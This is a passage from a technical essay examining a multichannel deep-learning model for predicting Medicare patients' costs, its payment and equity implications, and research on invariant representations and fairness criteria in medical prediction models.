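MedPAC calls this second situation favourable selection, and estimates that it will add $57 billion to Medicare's payments in 2026. Plans also record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do, which raises risk scores and adds another $22 billion. Overall, MedPAC expects Medicare to spend 14% more on these members than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. The estimate is controversial, and Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby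 event*, reports that the commission's chair, Amol Navathe, defended it before an industry audience in September.

### Why a very sick patient's claims are tangled

Suppose the insurer receives 13 codes for Ruth's care on Tuesday, of which five are for diagnoses, four for procedures and four for drugs. The claims don't show the order of the codes, which visit led to which, or whether the following week's visits continue the same treatment.

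A network that treats the day as a single bag of codes learns from which codes occur together. Thirteen codes make 78 pairs, and many of those pairs are unrelated, such as the dietitian's procedure code and a cancer drug. If a man sees one doctor for a sore throat, has one test and collects one antibiotic, his three codes make three pairs, all related, so blending them does little harm. The share of accidental pairs is likely to grow with the number of providers a patient sees in a day.

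If the network handles each type of code separately, it starts with only the 22 pairs in which both codes are the same type. This removes many accidental pairs, but also some useful ones, such as insulin and diabetes, which later steps of the model have to recover.

Costs also come from different types of care in different groups. In *Segmenting high-cost Medicare patients into potentially actionable cohorts*, Joynt, Figueroa and colleagues (2017) sorted Medicare patients into the six levels of need that Morid and Liu Sheng use, and looked at the most expensive tenth of all patients. Frail elderly patients in that tenth cost an average of $70,196, about two thirds of it for hospital stays and the care that followed them. Patients under 65 with a disability or end-stage kidney disease cost almost the same, $71,210, but nearly a third of that was for prescription drugs. A model that blends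 drug codes with other codes could easily lose this difference.

### From a day's codes to a predicted cost

Morid and Liu Sheng's model has a separate channel for each type of code and each type of cost. Each channel takes in its data for the whole year, in date order. The drug channel, for example, has four codes for Ruth's Tuesday and none for most other days.

The model first turns each day's codes into numbers with Doc2Vec, a method that researchers developed for text. Doc2Vec gives every document a list of numbers and adjusts the list until it is good at predicting which words the document contains. Here a day takes the place of the document and the codes take the place of the words. In the simplest version of the method, the probability of code c on day d is:

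P(c | d) = e^(u_c · v_d) / Σ_k e^(u_k · v_d)

The list v_d describes the day, u_c describes the code, and the sum runs over all possible codes. Training raises this probability for the codes that occurred. Two days with similar codes therefore get similar lists, even if they share no codes. This version does not use word order, which suits claims because codes with the same date have no known order.

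Next, a recurrent network goes through the days in sequence. At each day it combines the new numbers with a running summary of the days before:

h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1))

Here x_t is the day's numbers, h_t is the updated summary, and f is a function the network learns. The model is bidirectional, so a second network of the same kind processes the year backwards. A scan in March may have been routine or may have led to surgery in April, and only the backward pass can use the surgery when it processes the scan. The model predicts the next year after the whole current year is over, so the backward pass does not leak information from the future.

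An attention step then decides how much each day should count. The network gives day t a score s_t and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_t = e^(s_t) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

Suppose Ruth had only three days with claims, and the network scores her chemotherapy at 2, a kidney clinic at 1 and an eye test at 0. These scores give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A plain average would give the eye test a third of the weight, and each additional minor appointment would further dilute the important ones.

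Finally, the model combines the channels and calculates the cost as a weighted sum of the resulting numbers plus a constant. This step is linear, like the logistic score described earlier but without the conversion to a probability. If the earlier steps have not captured an interaction between a drug and a diagnosis, this step can only add their separate effects. Insulin and kidney failure, for example, would each add an amount to the predicted cost, but together they could not add more than the sum of those amounts.

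The journal received the manuscript in December 2021, which may explain why the experiment used recurrent networks and Doc2Vec instead of the transformers now common in work on patient records. The idea of separate channels does not depend on these methods.

### How the gap changed

Morid and Liu Sheng tested the model on about 111,000 Medicare patients in Utah and, as an external check, on about 134,000 people in California. The strongest existing cost model they compared it with was one of their own, from *Learning Hidden Patterns from Patient Multivariate Time Series Data* (Morid, Sheng and colleagues, 2020). That model treated a patient's claims as measurements that change over time and searched them for patterns with a convolutional network, a type best known for recognizing images.

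The new model has separate channels, Doc2Vec and attention, so any of the three could explain an improvement over an older model. The most informative comparison is therefore an ablation, which removes one component and keeps the others. In this one, both networks have Doc2Vec and attention, but only one separates the types of data. The figures are MAPE for the Utah patients.

| | Single channel | Separate channels | Relative change |
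|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 60.8% | 46.8% | −23% |
| Relatively healthy | 30.9% | 28.9% | −6% |
| Disabled or with end-stage kidney disease | 114.7% | 87.5% | −24% |
| Gap between the two groups, in points | 83.8 | 58.6 | −30% |
| Ratio between the two groups | 3.7 | 3.0 | −18% |

The gap narrowed in both absolute and relative terms, and error fell in both groups. But the error for disabled patients was still three times that for relatively healthy ones. At 87.5%, it was also far higher than the 30.9% for relatively healthy patients before the change.

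The study's main results by severity come from a comparison with a weaker single-channel network, so some of the improvement attributed to separate channels comes from other components. The study also reports two different overall errors for the single-channel network with Doc2Vec and attention, 60.8% in the ablation and 56.4% in an appendix. If the lower figure is right, separating the data reduced overall error by 17% rather than 23%, and the errors for the individual groups might need correcting too.

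In California, the corresponding gap fell from 80.2 points to 57.3, much as in Utah, but the ratio hardly moved, from 4.95 to 4.87. These figures imply that error fell from about 20% to 15% in the better-served group and from about 100% to 72% in the other, a relative drop of just over a quarter in each. In Utah, by contrast, error fell by a much larger proportion for disabled patients than for healthy patients. The gap in percentage points narrowed in both states, but there is much less support for the idea that separate channels help high-need patients disproportionately.

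Because underestimates cannot exceed 100%, an average error above 100% means that the single-channel network predicted more than double the true cost for some disabled patients in Utah. Very large percentage errors come from people whose costs turned out to be low, and there are probably many of them in this group. Joynt and colleagues found that only 14% of patients under 65 with a disability or kidney failure were among the most expensive tenth of Medicare patients. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lower predictions for disabled people who needed little care that year. This makes the predictions more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily mean the network is better at identifying people who are about to need a great deal of care.

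### The entropy index

To score how mixed each patient's claims are, Morid and Liu Sheng used entropy, a standard measure of disorder. For a set of codes in which code i makes up a share p_i, it is:

H = −Σ_i p_i × log₁₀(p_i)

The minus sign, misprinted in the study's appendix, makes the result positive, because the logarithm of a share below 1 is negative. Entropy is zero if all the codes are the same and rises as they become more varied and more evenly spread.

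In an invented example, Ruth's diagnosis codes on one day are colon cancer three times, diabetes twice and kidney disease once. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the entropy is 0.15 + 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.44. Daniel has only one diagnosis code on the day of his visit for a cough, so his entropy is zero. Ruth's four drugs are all different, so each has a share of 1/4 and the entropy is log₁₀(4), or 0.60. Her two different procedures give log₁₀(2), or 0.30. A multichannel index uses diagnoses, drugs and procedures, so it can identify a patient with a single diagnosis but a confusing mixture of drugs.

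The index ignores what the codes mean, so four creams for a rash have the same entropy as four chemotherapy drugs. This makes the index useful for testing the explanation behind the model. If separate channels help with the data by reducing its heterogeneity, they should help most in the fifth of patients with the highest entropy, including those who are not especially ill.

But a larger gain in that fifth would not show that separate channels caused it. Patients with highly mixed claims usually have more claims, and a larger network can make better use of a long record than a small one can, even without separate channels. A better test would compare patients who have the same number of codes but different entropy. For example, ten visits for the same dialysis treatment leave a long record with low entropy.

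### Overpayments and underpayments

Morid and Liu Sheng also converted the errors into money by treating each prediction as the payment a plan would receive. On average, separate channels reduced overpayments by 16.4% and underpayments by 19.3%. These figures also come from comparisons with weaker single-channel networks, so they probably overstate the effect of the channels alone.

The study adds overpayments and underpayments together in a measure it labels "Netpay". Despite the name, errors in opposite directions do not cancel. The total amount of misallocated money is a reasonable way to judge a payment formula, but it is not the amount a government or employer would save, because correcting an underpayment raises the payer's spending by the same amount.

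Suppose a payer overpays $100 million for some members and underpays $90 million for others. With the reductions above, overpayments fall to $83.6 million and underpayments to $72.6 million, so misdirected money falls from $190 million to about $156 million. But the payer's net excess, overpayments minus underpayments, rises from $10 million to $11 million, so the more accurate predictions distribute money better among members without saving the payer any.

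The size of a group's prediction errors does not show whether Medicare overpays or underpays plans for that group. An individual-level measure such as MAPE can be very high even when plans are, on average, overpaid. MedPAC compared payments with medical costs for members with end-stage kidney disease, who belong to the group with the largest errors in the Utah results. Plans roughly broke even on these members in 2018, before administrative costs. By 2023, payments exceeded medical costs by 12%, and 93% of these members were in contracts that received more for kidney patients than they spent on their care. However, Medicare's formula is not the Utah model, and plans may be underpaid for people with other disabilities.

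### Other explanations for the gain

The two networks in the ablation differ in size as well as structure. The network with separate channels has 929,542 parameters, 60% more than the 582,145 in the single-channel network. A larger network can fit more complicated patterns, which are more common in sick patients with long records. Enlarging the single-channel network to the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from size. Another useful control would keep the separate channels but assign codes to them at random. If the gain remained, separating drugs from diagnoses could not be the reason for it.

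More detailed timing could also contribute. A claims model can summarize a patient's year by month, week or day. Monthly totals for Ruth would combine her oncology appointments with everything else that happened that month, while daily data would preserve the sequence. If a model with separate channels uses daily data and its competitor uses coarser periods, the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. In the error decomposition, when two models receive the same data, the better one must have less bias or variance, but finer dates add information and so can also reduce noise.

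Using the same claims for the model's inputs, the severity groups and the entropy index creates another problem. A disabled patient whose doctors record few diagnoses may be classed as relatively healthy. The model would probably underestimate that person's cost, and the error would be included in the healthy group's results. Recording practices differ enough for this to matter. MedPAC estimates that more intensive coding made 2024 risk scores about 14% higher for people in Medicare Advantage than for similar people in traditional Medicare. The same patient could therefore fall into different severity groups depending on the type of insurance.

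Morid and Liu Sheng also excluded patients with fewer than two claims a year. This is practical, because a model can learn little from an almost empty record and percentage errors become very large when true costs are close to zero. But it would exclude Daniel, who had a single visit. The study therefore provides little evidence about people whose records are thin because they cannot afford care or keep putting it off, although they are among those for whom an improvement would matter most.

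### Need, race and the cost of care

The model does not use age, sex or ethnicity, and the study groups patients by medical need. The study's results therefore do not show whether separate channels would narrow a gap between Black and white patients or between men and women. A gap by need and a gap by race can even run in opposite directions.

The consultancy Avalere Health's *Assessing the MA Risk-Adjustment Model’s Accuracy Among Subpopulations* reports that Medicare's own formula predicts too little spending for Black and Hispanic members and too much for white members among those with at least five of its disease categories. Among members with four or fewer, the errors are reversed. Averaging over everyone would partly hide both errors. A new model that raised predictions for all members with many conditions would correct the underprediction for Black and Hispanic members but worsen the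 overprediction for white members.

A model that accurately predicts its target, cost, can still understate how ill Black patients are, as the 2019 audit of the care-management algorithm showed. *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023) found a related pattern in Medicare, where the current formula overpredicts the costs of Black and Hispanic members living in the community by $376 to $1,264 a year. After adjustment for risk, these members cost less than white members, although their health and ability to function were worse.

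A more accurate model would remove this overprediction, but plans would then receive less for Black and Hispanic members, whose low spending may partly reflect care they never got. The 2023 analysis argues that accurate prediction is not the purpose of risk adjustment, and that payments should exceed current spending for groups with a history of disadvantage. It adds that including social risk factors as predictors may be counterproductive, because the formula would then predict lower spending for disadvantaged people, who currently cost less.

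Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to act on this argument. Policymakers choose a fair level of spending for each group, and one of two methods makes the predictions meet those targets. Constrained regression changes the payments attached to particular health conditions, while the other method adjusts the predictions afterwards. In data on more than 4.3 million people, both met the targets without a loss of predictive performance. Neither method depends on how the codes are represented, so a payer could apply such a correction to the output of a model with separate channels. The channels alone would not make the correction, because the model learns from actual costs.

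The objection is weaker for some uses of the model, such as budgeting for next year's bills. An insurer needs to predict its actual spending, and more accurate predictions for disabled patients make its budget more reliable. The objection applies when insurers use the same predictions to decide how much care a person can get.

### What insurers could do with a better model

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, is considering changes to the programme's formula. Its *RFI Now Open for Comments on Potential Improvements to Medicare Advantage* (2025) invited proposals, including new methods of risk adjustment. One candidate, inferred risk, would measure a person's health from the services they have used instead of their recorded diagnoses.

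Fiedler (2026), of the Brookings Institution, warns in his response that this approach could seriously distort care. It would probably need a rich set of services as predictors to match the accuracy of the current formula, and plans would then have a reason to encourage those services. Suppose a procedure costs a plan $1,000 and raises the next year's payment by $700. The net cost to the plan is only $300, which makes a procedure of doubtful value much easier to approve. Plans already exploit the current formula by recording more diagnoses, but Fiedler thinks this mostly does not affect treatment directly.

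The model with separate channels combines diagnoses with procedures, drugs and past payments. Fiedler is more favourable to combinations, provided that officials choose services that doctors are unlikely to order without good reason. The formula for individual and small-group insurance already includes some prescription drugs, which modestly improved its predictions. A network that takes in every procedure and drug code does not select services in this way. Its accuracy was also measured on past claims, from a period when no payment depended on its predictions, and plans would change their behaviour once payments did.

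Fiedler also suggests a simpler way to protect plans that have very expensive members. Medicare could reimburse a share of each person's spending above a threshold and use the diagnosis formula for the rest. This would reduce a plan's losses on patients like Ruth without better predictions of their costs, but the plan would have less reason to control their spending once they passed the threshold.

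Morid and Liu Sheng warn that insurers could instead keep the better model for themselves and use it to select patients. Suppose Medicare's formula pays $14,000 each for two people with the same age, sex and diagnoses. A plan's private model also uses their drugs and past procedures, and predicts that one will cost $9,000 and the other $19,000. The plan can expect to gain $5,000 on the first and lose $5,000 on the second. It can act on this without refusing anyone. MedPAC notes that plans can design benefits that appeal less to people whose costs the formula underestimates, and Fiedler suggests that the same incentive may be one reason Medicare Advantage plans tend to have narrow networks of doctors.

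The effect of more accurate predictions therefore depends on who has them. If Medicare used them to set payments, it would pay close to $9,000 for one of these people and $19,000 for the other, and the plan would have little reason to prefer either. If only the plan has them, it can more easily identify the person who is harder to insure, and plans could try hardest to avoid high-need patients, for whom the model improves most in percentage points.

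## What making representations alike across groups guarantees

Morid and Liu Sheng gave their claims model no information about sex or ethnicity, but leaving a characteristic out of a model's inputs does not keep it out of the representation. Liao and Voldman (2023), in *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, trained networks to predict death or the severity of organ failure from intensive care measurements recorded over time in MIMIC-IV. The networks never received a patient's sex, age or race. The researchers then froze each network and trained a second model, called a probe, to predict these characteristics from its representations. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 for sex, 0.87 for whether a patient was above the median age, and 0.81 for race. Without retraining, the same networks and probes still reached 0.73,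 0.79 and 0.77 on records from eICU, the database of US intensive care patients.

Findings like these have led many researchers to train models whose representations are distributed similarly across groups, either among all patients (marginal invariance) or only among patients with the same outcome (class-conditional invariance). The two versions affect performance gaps differently.

### Encoding and shortcuts

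The argument for making representations alike across groups depends on the harm that shortcuts can do. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) define shortcut learning as occurring when a patient characteristic affects a model in a way that changes its fairness without considerably improving its performance. For example, fluid around the lungs is more common in older people. A model that treats signs of age on an X-ray as evidence of fluid is likely to miss fluid in younger patients and report it in older patients who don't have it.

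Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for shortcuts in 3,456 models that they had trained on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. The better a probe could recover a characteristic from a model, the larger the model's performance gap tended to be. For models that rule out disease, the gap was the difference between young and old patients in how often the model called ill patients healthy, and its correlation with the recovery of age was 0.82. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model encoded race far more strongly than radiologists did, had larger performance gaps, and missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients.

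But Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a probe's success doesn't show that a model uses the information. For example, if a representation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and disease depends on their sum while sex depends on their difference, a probe can recover sex by subtracting one number from the other. If the sum and the difference are unrelated, the disease prediction still carries no information about sex. Glocker and colleagues also found that part of the difference in error rates between racial groups disappeared when they resampled the test patients to give the groups similar ages and disease prevalence.

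Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 X-rays to measure separately how well representations encode patient characteristics and how much predictions rely on them. They removed the part of each representation that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic, then retrained the final step. Sex was the easiest characteristic to recover, with an AUROC of 0.94, but removing it lowered the average AUROC for ten X-ray findings by less than 0.001. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015, while the average gap in AUROC between racial groups was 0.069. Heart failure was harder to recover, with an AUROC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the average AUROC by 0.018. These results cover only linear use of the information, and a more flexible probe could still recover sex after the removal, with an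 AUROC of 0.97.

Brown and colleagues tested for shortcuts more directly. They trained many copies of a model to encode a characteristic to different degrees, then checked whether the performance gap changed with the strength of the encoding. In one experiment, they selected the training X-rays so that patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 11 years older than those without. Weakening the encoding of age then roughly halved the gap, with a slight loss of accuracy. When they instead selected X-rays so that patients with and without fluid were similar in age, changing the encoding had no systematic effect on the gap.

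The test can also suggest that an encoding is not the cause of a performance gap, even when it appears to be. A model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients, and the acne patients in its training data were 19 years younger on average than the other patients. But weakening the age encoding did not reliably change the gap, so the gap probably had another cause.

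### How training removes group information

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict a patient's group from the representation. The main network learns to predict the outcome while making the adversary fail. It minimizes

L = L_outcome − λ × L_group

where L_outcome is its own error, L_group is the adversary's error, and λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. In practice, the adversary calculates how a change in the representation would improve its guess, and the main network makes the opposite change.

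Distribution matching needs no adversary. During training, the computer measures the distance between the groups' representations and adds it to the error that the network must reduce. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity within group 0) + (average similarity within group 1) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

With a suitable measure of similarity, this distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

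Normalizing flows are reversible functions that turn one distribution into another and let us calculate how probable each value is. A fair normalizing flow uses a separate function for each group and trains the functions until their outputs have the same distribution. In a simple example, average blood pressure is 140 in one group and 130 in the other, with the same spread, and each function subtracts its group's average so that both groups centre on zero. A reading of 135 then becomes −5 in the first group and +5 in the second, so patients with the same blood pressure get different values. An advantage of flows is that the probabilities give an upper limit on how well any probe could recover the group, provided the model has estimated the original distributions correctly.

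### Marginal invariance and the error bound

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness*, connect the two versions of invariance to the standard fairness criteria, mostly by combining results that mathematicians had already proved. For a representation z and a group a, marginal invariance means:

p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a

If the model calculates its score from z alone, the scores also have the same distribution in every group. Any single threshold then flags the same share of each group, a property called demographic parity.

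When prevalence differs, parity forces the model to make errors. Let q be the share of patients flagged in both groups, π_a the prevalence in group a, and e_a the share of that group for whom the prediction is wrong. Wrong predictions are either false alarms or missed cases. The flagged share exceeds the prevalence by the false alarms minus the missed cases, and this difference cannot be larger than the two kinds of error added together. So e₀ ≥ |q − π₀| and e₁ ≥ |q − π₁|. Adding the two gives:

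e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − q| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With prevalences of 30% and 10%, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 20 percentage points. The choice of q determines how the errors are split between the groups. The table gives the fewest possible errors per 100 patients in each group.

| Share flagged in both groups | Group 0 (prevalence 30%) | Group 1 (prevalence 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 missed cases | No errors |
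| 20% | 10 missed cases | 10 false alarms |
| 30% | No errors | 20 false alarms |

Flagging 20% of each group divides the errors equally between them, although the errors are missed cases in one group and false alarms in the other. Flagging 10% of each puts all the errors in group 0, where the model misses two thirds of the cases.

The bound is a minimum, and most clinical models already make many errors. If a model is wrong for 15% of each group, its error rates sum to 30 points, and the bound alone does not show that parity would make the model worse. If parity is only approximate and the flagged shares differ by Δ, the minimum falls to |π₀ − π₁| − Δ.

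Parity also rules out equalized odds for any useful model when prevalence differs. The flagged share of a group is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the group's prevalence, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. If both groups had the same TPR and FPR, their flagged shares would differ by (π₀ − π₁) × (TPR − FPR). Parity requires this difference to be zero, which happens only if the model flags patients with and without the outcome equally often. Under parity, the same formula gives an equalized odds gap of at least |π₀ − π₁| × (TPR − FPR). If TPR is 50 percentage points above FPR in either group, a 20-point difference in prevalence produces a gap of at least 10 points.

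Marginal invariance and calibration can both hold only if the two groups have the same prevalence. Marginal invariance gives both groups the same average score, while calibration makes each group's average score equal its prevalence.

### Class-conditional invariance and changes in prevalence

For an outcome y, class-conditional invariance means:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every group a and outcome y

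Among patients with the outcome, scores then have the same distribution in both groups, so any threshold misses the same share of them in each group. The same holds for patients without the outcome, so the model satisfies equalized odds. It may still flag more patients in the group where the outcome is more common.

Kleinberg and colleagues' proof implies that this version also conflicts with calibration by group, unless prevalence is equal across groups or prediction is perfect. The same score corresponds to a lower risk in the group where the disease is rarer. This conflict concerns the whole range of scores, but Parikh and colleagues note that a calibrated model can sometimes still have equal error rates at one chosen threshold.

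Class-conditional invariance can also hide differences among patients who share a diagnosis. In the New York heart failure records, for example, Black and Asian patients were sicker than white patients at their first recorded visit. If training gave heart failure patients the same distribution of representations in every group, it would have to represent some advanced cases in one group like milder cases in another. The method relies on recorded outcomes, so if nobody has recorded Daniel's diabetes, training would align his representation with those of healthy people in other groups.

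Making representations alike across groups among patients with the same outcome has an advantage over making them alike overall (marginal invariance) when prevalence changes. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved that a fixed model keeps its true and false positive rates in each group if prevalence changes but the distribution of features among patients with the same outcome in the same group does not. A model that satisfies equalized odds before the change therefore still satisfies it afterward. Parikh and colleagues extend the argument to representations and show that marginal invariance is not guaranteed to persist in the same way.

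The middle row of the table above shows why. In group 1, the model flags all 10 cases and 10 of the 90 other patients. If prevalence in that group rises to 20%, the model will flag all 20 cases and about 9 of the 80 others. It will then flag 29% of group 1 but still 20% of group 0, so parity will no longer hold.

The theorem requires that patients with the diagnosis remain similar to earlier ones when prevalence changes, which is a strict condition. Parikh and colleagues suggest that prevalence could change because doctors adopt new diagnostic criteria, but new criteria usually also change which patients count as cases. If the new criteria add milder cases, the theorem no longer applies.

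### Experiments with census data and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested these results on five non-medical tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular datasets covered income, occupation, neighbourhood crime, credit default and reoffending. The X-ray tasks were to detect an enlarged heart and to detect edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. To widen the differences in prevalence, the team removed half the positive examples from the group that had fewer. In the Dutch census data, where the model predicts who has a high-level occupation, this left a prevalence of 20% among women and 62% among men. In the edema test set, the prevalences were 21% and 31%.

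The table compares ordinary training with the strongest setting of the normalizing flows. The calibration gap is how much the average outcome minus the average prediction differs between the sexes.

| Data and training | AUROC | Probe AUROC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch census, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
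| Dutch census, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Enlarged heart, marginal | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

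On the Dutch data, marginal alignment nearly eliminated the parity gap, but the equalized odds gap grew sixfold and predictions became much worse. The summed error rates stayed above the theoretical minimum in all 2,040 evaluations across the five tables. Since that minimum is mathematically proven, this mainly shows that the calculations were right. The minimum was often far below the actual sums. With the original Dutch prevalences, for example, it was about 0.30, while the marginally aligned model's error rates summed to 0.70.

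On the X-rays, marginal alignment lowered both gaps. This is consistent with the theory, which rules out an equalized odds gap of zero but allows the gap to shrink if it starts out larger than it has to be. In the edema data, prevalence differs between the sexes by about 10 points. A model with this AUROC typically has a TPR about 50 points above its FPR, so with equal error rates, the share of men it flags would be about 5 points higher than the share of women. The ordinary model's flagged shares differed by 15 points, so it exaggerated the difference between the sexes, and some alignment could correct this.

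The results at intermediate strength fit this explanation. With half the weight on alignment, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.01 for an enlarged heart. At 95% weight, both gaps rose again to about 0.05, close to the minimum that parity imposes.

Calibration worsened in both X-ray tasks. At the strongest marginal setting, the edema model overestimated women's average risk by 7 percentage points and underestimated men's by 3. Its average prediction was about 27% for women and 28% for men, although 21% of women and 31% of men had edema. A clinic that used these probabilities to order follow-up tests would order too many for women and too few for men.

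In a separate test, the team trained models on data with equal prevalence across groups, then widened the prevalence difference between groups in the test data. The marginally aligned model's parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional model's equalized odds gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03.

The evidence for class-conditional alignment in the five tables is weaker than these figures suggest, because the study's results are inconsistent. In its summary, the equalized odds gap on the income data falls from 0.28 to 0.08 after class-conditional alignment. In its run-by-run results for what should be the same models, the gap is 0.41 to 0.48, which would mean it grew. On the Dutch data, the run-by-run gap is 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than with ordinary training. The X-ray results are better evidence that the method can reduce differences in error rates, because they don't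 have this discrepancy.

### Why removal was incomplete

None of the methods removed all information about sex from the representations while keeping predictions useful. After the strongest alignment, probes still predicted sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some of the remaining information about sex is unavoidable under class-conditional invariance. If 62% of men and 20% of women have an outcome, any representation that helps predict the outcome also helps predict a person's sex.

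Adversarial training removed much less. Probes recovered sex from the adversarially trained edema models with an AUROC of 0.95. Each network is trained against one particular adversary, so a new probe may still detect information that the adversary missed. In a smaller comparison of 51 configurations, several methods left little that a linear probe could use, but more flexible probes still recovered sex. The methods that came close to full removal usually lost accuracy. One of them reduced probes to guessing, but its AUROC for edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. Complete removal does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that gives every patient the same prediction also achieves it. Parikh and colleagues leave open why removal works better with some methods and datasets than with others.

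Incomplete removal of information about sex has little effect on the team's conclusion about fairness criteria, because parity, error rates and calibration depend on the scores, and the scores came close to satisfying parity even when the representations still revealed sex. The team also aligned the scores directly on the Dutch data, without changing the representation, and got similar results. The parity gap fell to 0.01 and the equalized odds gap rose to 0.26.

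The experiments provide less evidence about how much accuracy would fall if all demographic information were removed from representations of medical images. Accuracy fell by only about 0.01 on the X-rays, but much of the information about sex remained, and removing the rest could lower accuracy further. The adversarially trained edema models had an equalized odds gap of only 0.03 but still encoded sex almost perfectly. Parikh and colleagues infer that the benefits other researchers credited to removing demographic information probably came from weakening it.

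When an organization shares a representation for others to build on, exact marginal invariance would guarantee parity in later predictions of any outcome, but approximate invariance does not. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations intended to be fair for one outcome in the Heritage Health data, then used them to predict others. For outcomes only weakly related to the first, the parity gap was sometimes larger than with no fairness training.

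### When removing information can help

The bound shows that parity can substantially reduce accuracy. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ask instead whether removing group information can ever improve predictions, in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They divide a model's input into features that the disease causes, X_Z, and features that group membership causes, X_A. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z might be the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if X_A does not help predict the recorded outcome once X_Z is known.

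Three kinds of difference between groups can bias data in this sense. The disease may look different in one group, for example because doctors diagnose that group later (a presentation disparity). It may be more common in one group (a prevalence disparity). Doctors may also label the same condition differently across groups, for example because they test one group less (an annotation disparity).

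Jones and colleagues then define two things that invariant training should achieve. Let I(U; V) be the mutual information between U and V, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Training is effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have kept:

I(group; ordinary representation) > I(group; invariant representation) = 0

It is harmless if, in the patients on whom the hospital uses the model, the invariant representation contains as much information about the outcome as the full input:

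I(outcome; invariant representation) = I(outcome; X_Z and X_A)

An ordinary model keeps X_A only if it helps to predict outcomes in the training data, so invariant training can change the model only if X_A is informative there. Invariant training can be harmless only if X_A is uninformative in the patients the hospital uses the model on. When both sets of patients come from the same population, X_A can't be informative in one and uninformative in the other, so removing group information either changes nothing or discards something useful.

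The proof assumes that an ordinary model learns to ignore irrelevant features. With too few patients it may not, and Jones and colleagues accept that invariance might then help by simplifying what the model has to learn. The proof also assumes that an invariant representation depends only on X_Z, the disease features. When prevalence differs between groups, these features correlate with group, so exact marginal invariance would require discarding part of X_Z as well, which strengthens the proof's conclusion.

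One study compared ordinary training with adversarial methods, including a class-conditional one, in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. When training and test patients came from the same population, the adversarial methods never clearly improved accuracy for either group and sometimes reduced it for both.

The team then damaged the training data for one group and tested the models on undamaged data. They blurred half of that group's positive images, deleted half, or relabelled half as negative. Adversarial training helped the group with damaged data only after blurring, and only when a probe could easily recover group membership from the images. When group membership was hard to recover, adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because features that reveal the group are then entangled with features that reveal the disease.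 The class-conditional method showed the same pattern.

The relabelling result suggests that hiding group membership may do little to improve predictions for groups that doctors undertest. It brought the undertested group's estimated risk closer to the truth in the earlier invented infection example, but it made little difference to accuracy in these experiments. However, blurring or relabelling images only crudely imitates real bias. Real data with known biases, and matching test data without them, are hard to find, and a developer who had unbiased data could train on them instead.

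### The case for partial invariance

Defenders of invariance can accept this argument and still favor invariance, because hospitals often use models on patients who differ from the training population, and a shortcut that helps in one hospital may fail in another. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A model's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps in the other collections.

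For each training method, the team chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston and compared that model's gap outside Boston with the smallest gap any model achieved there. On average across 42 settings, adversarial training came closest to that smallest gap. Choosing the model from which a probe recovered the least group information also worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

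This is good evidence that weakening the encoding of a patient's group can help a model in a new hospital, but it doesn't show that removing the encoding completely would help. Yang and colleagues measured encoding with a linear probe, which can miss a great deal, and the same kind of adversarial training left sex almost fully recoverable in Parikh and colleagues' experiments. However, among models that rule out disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

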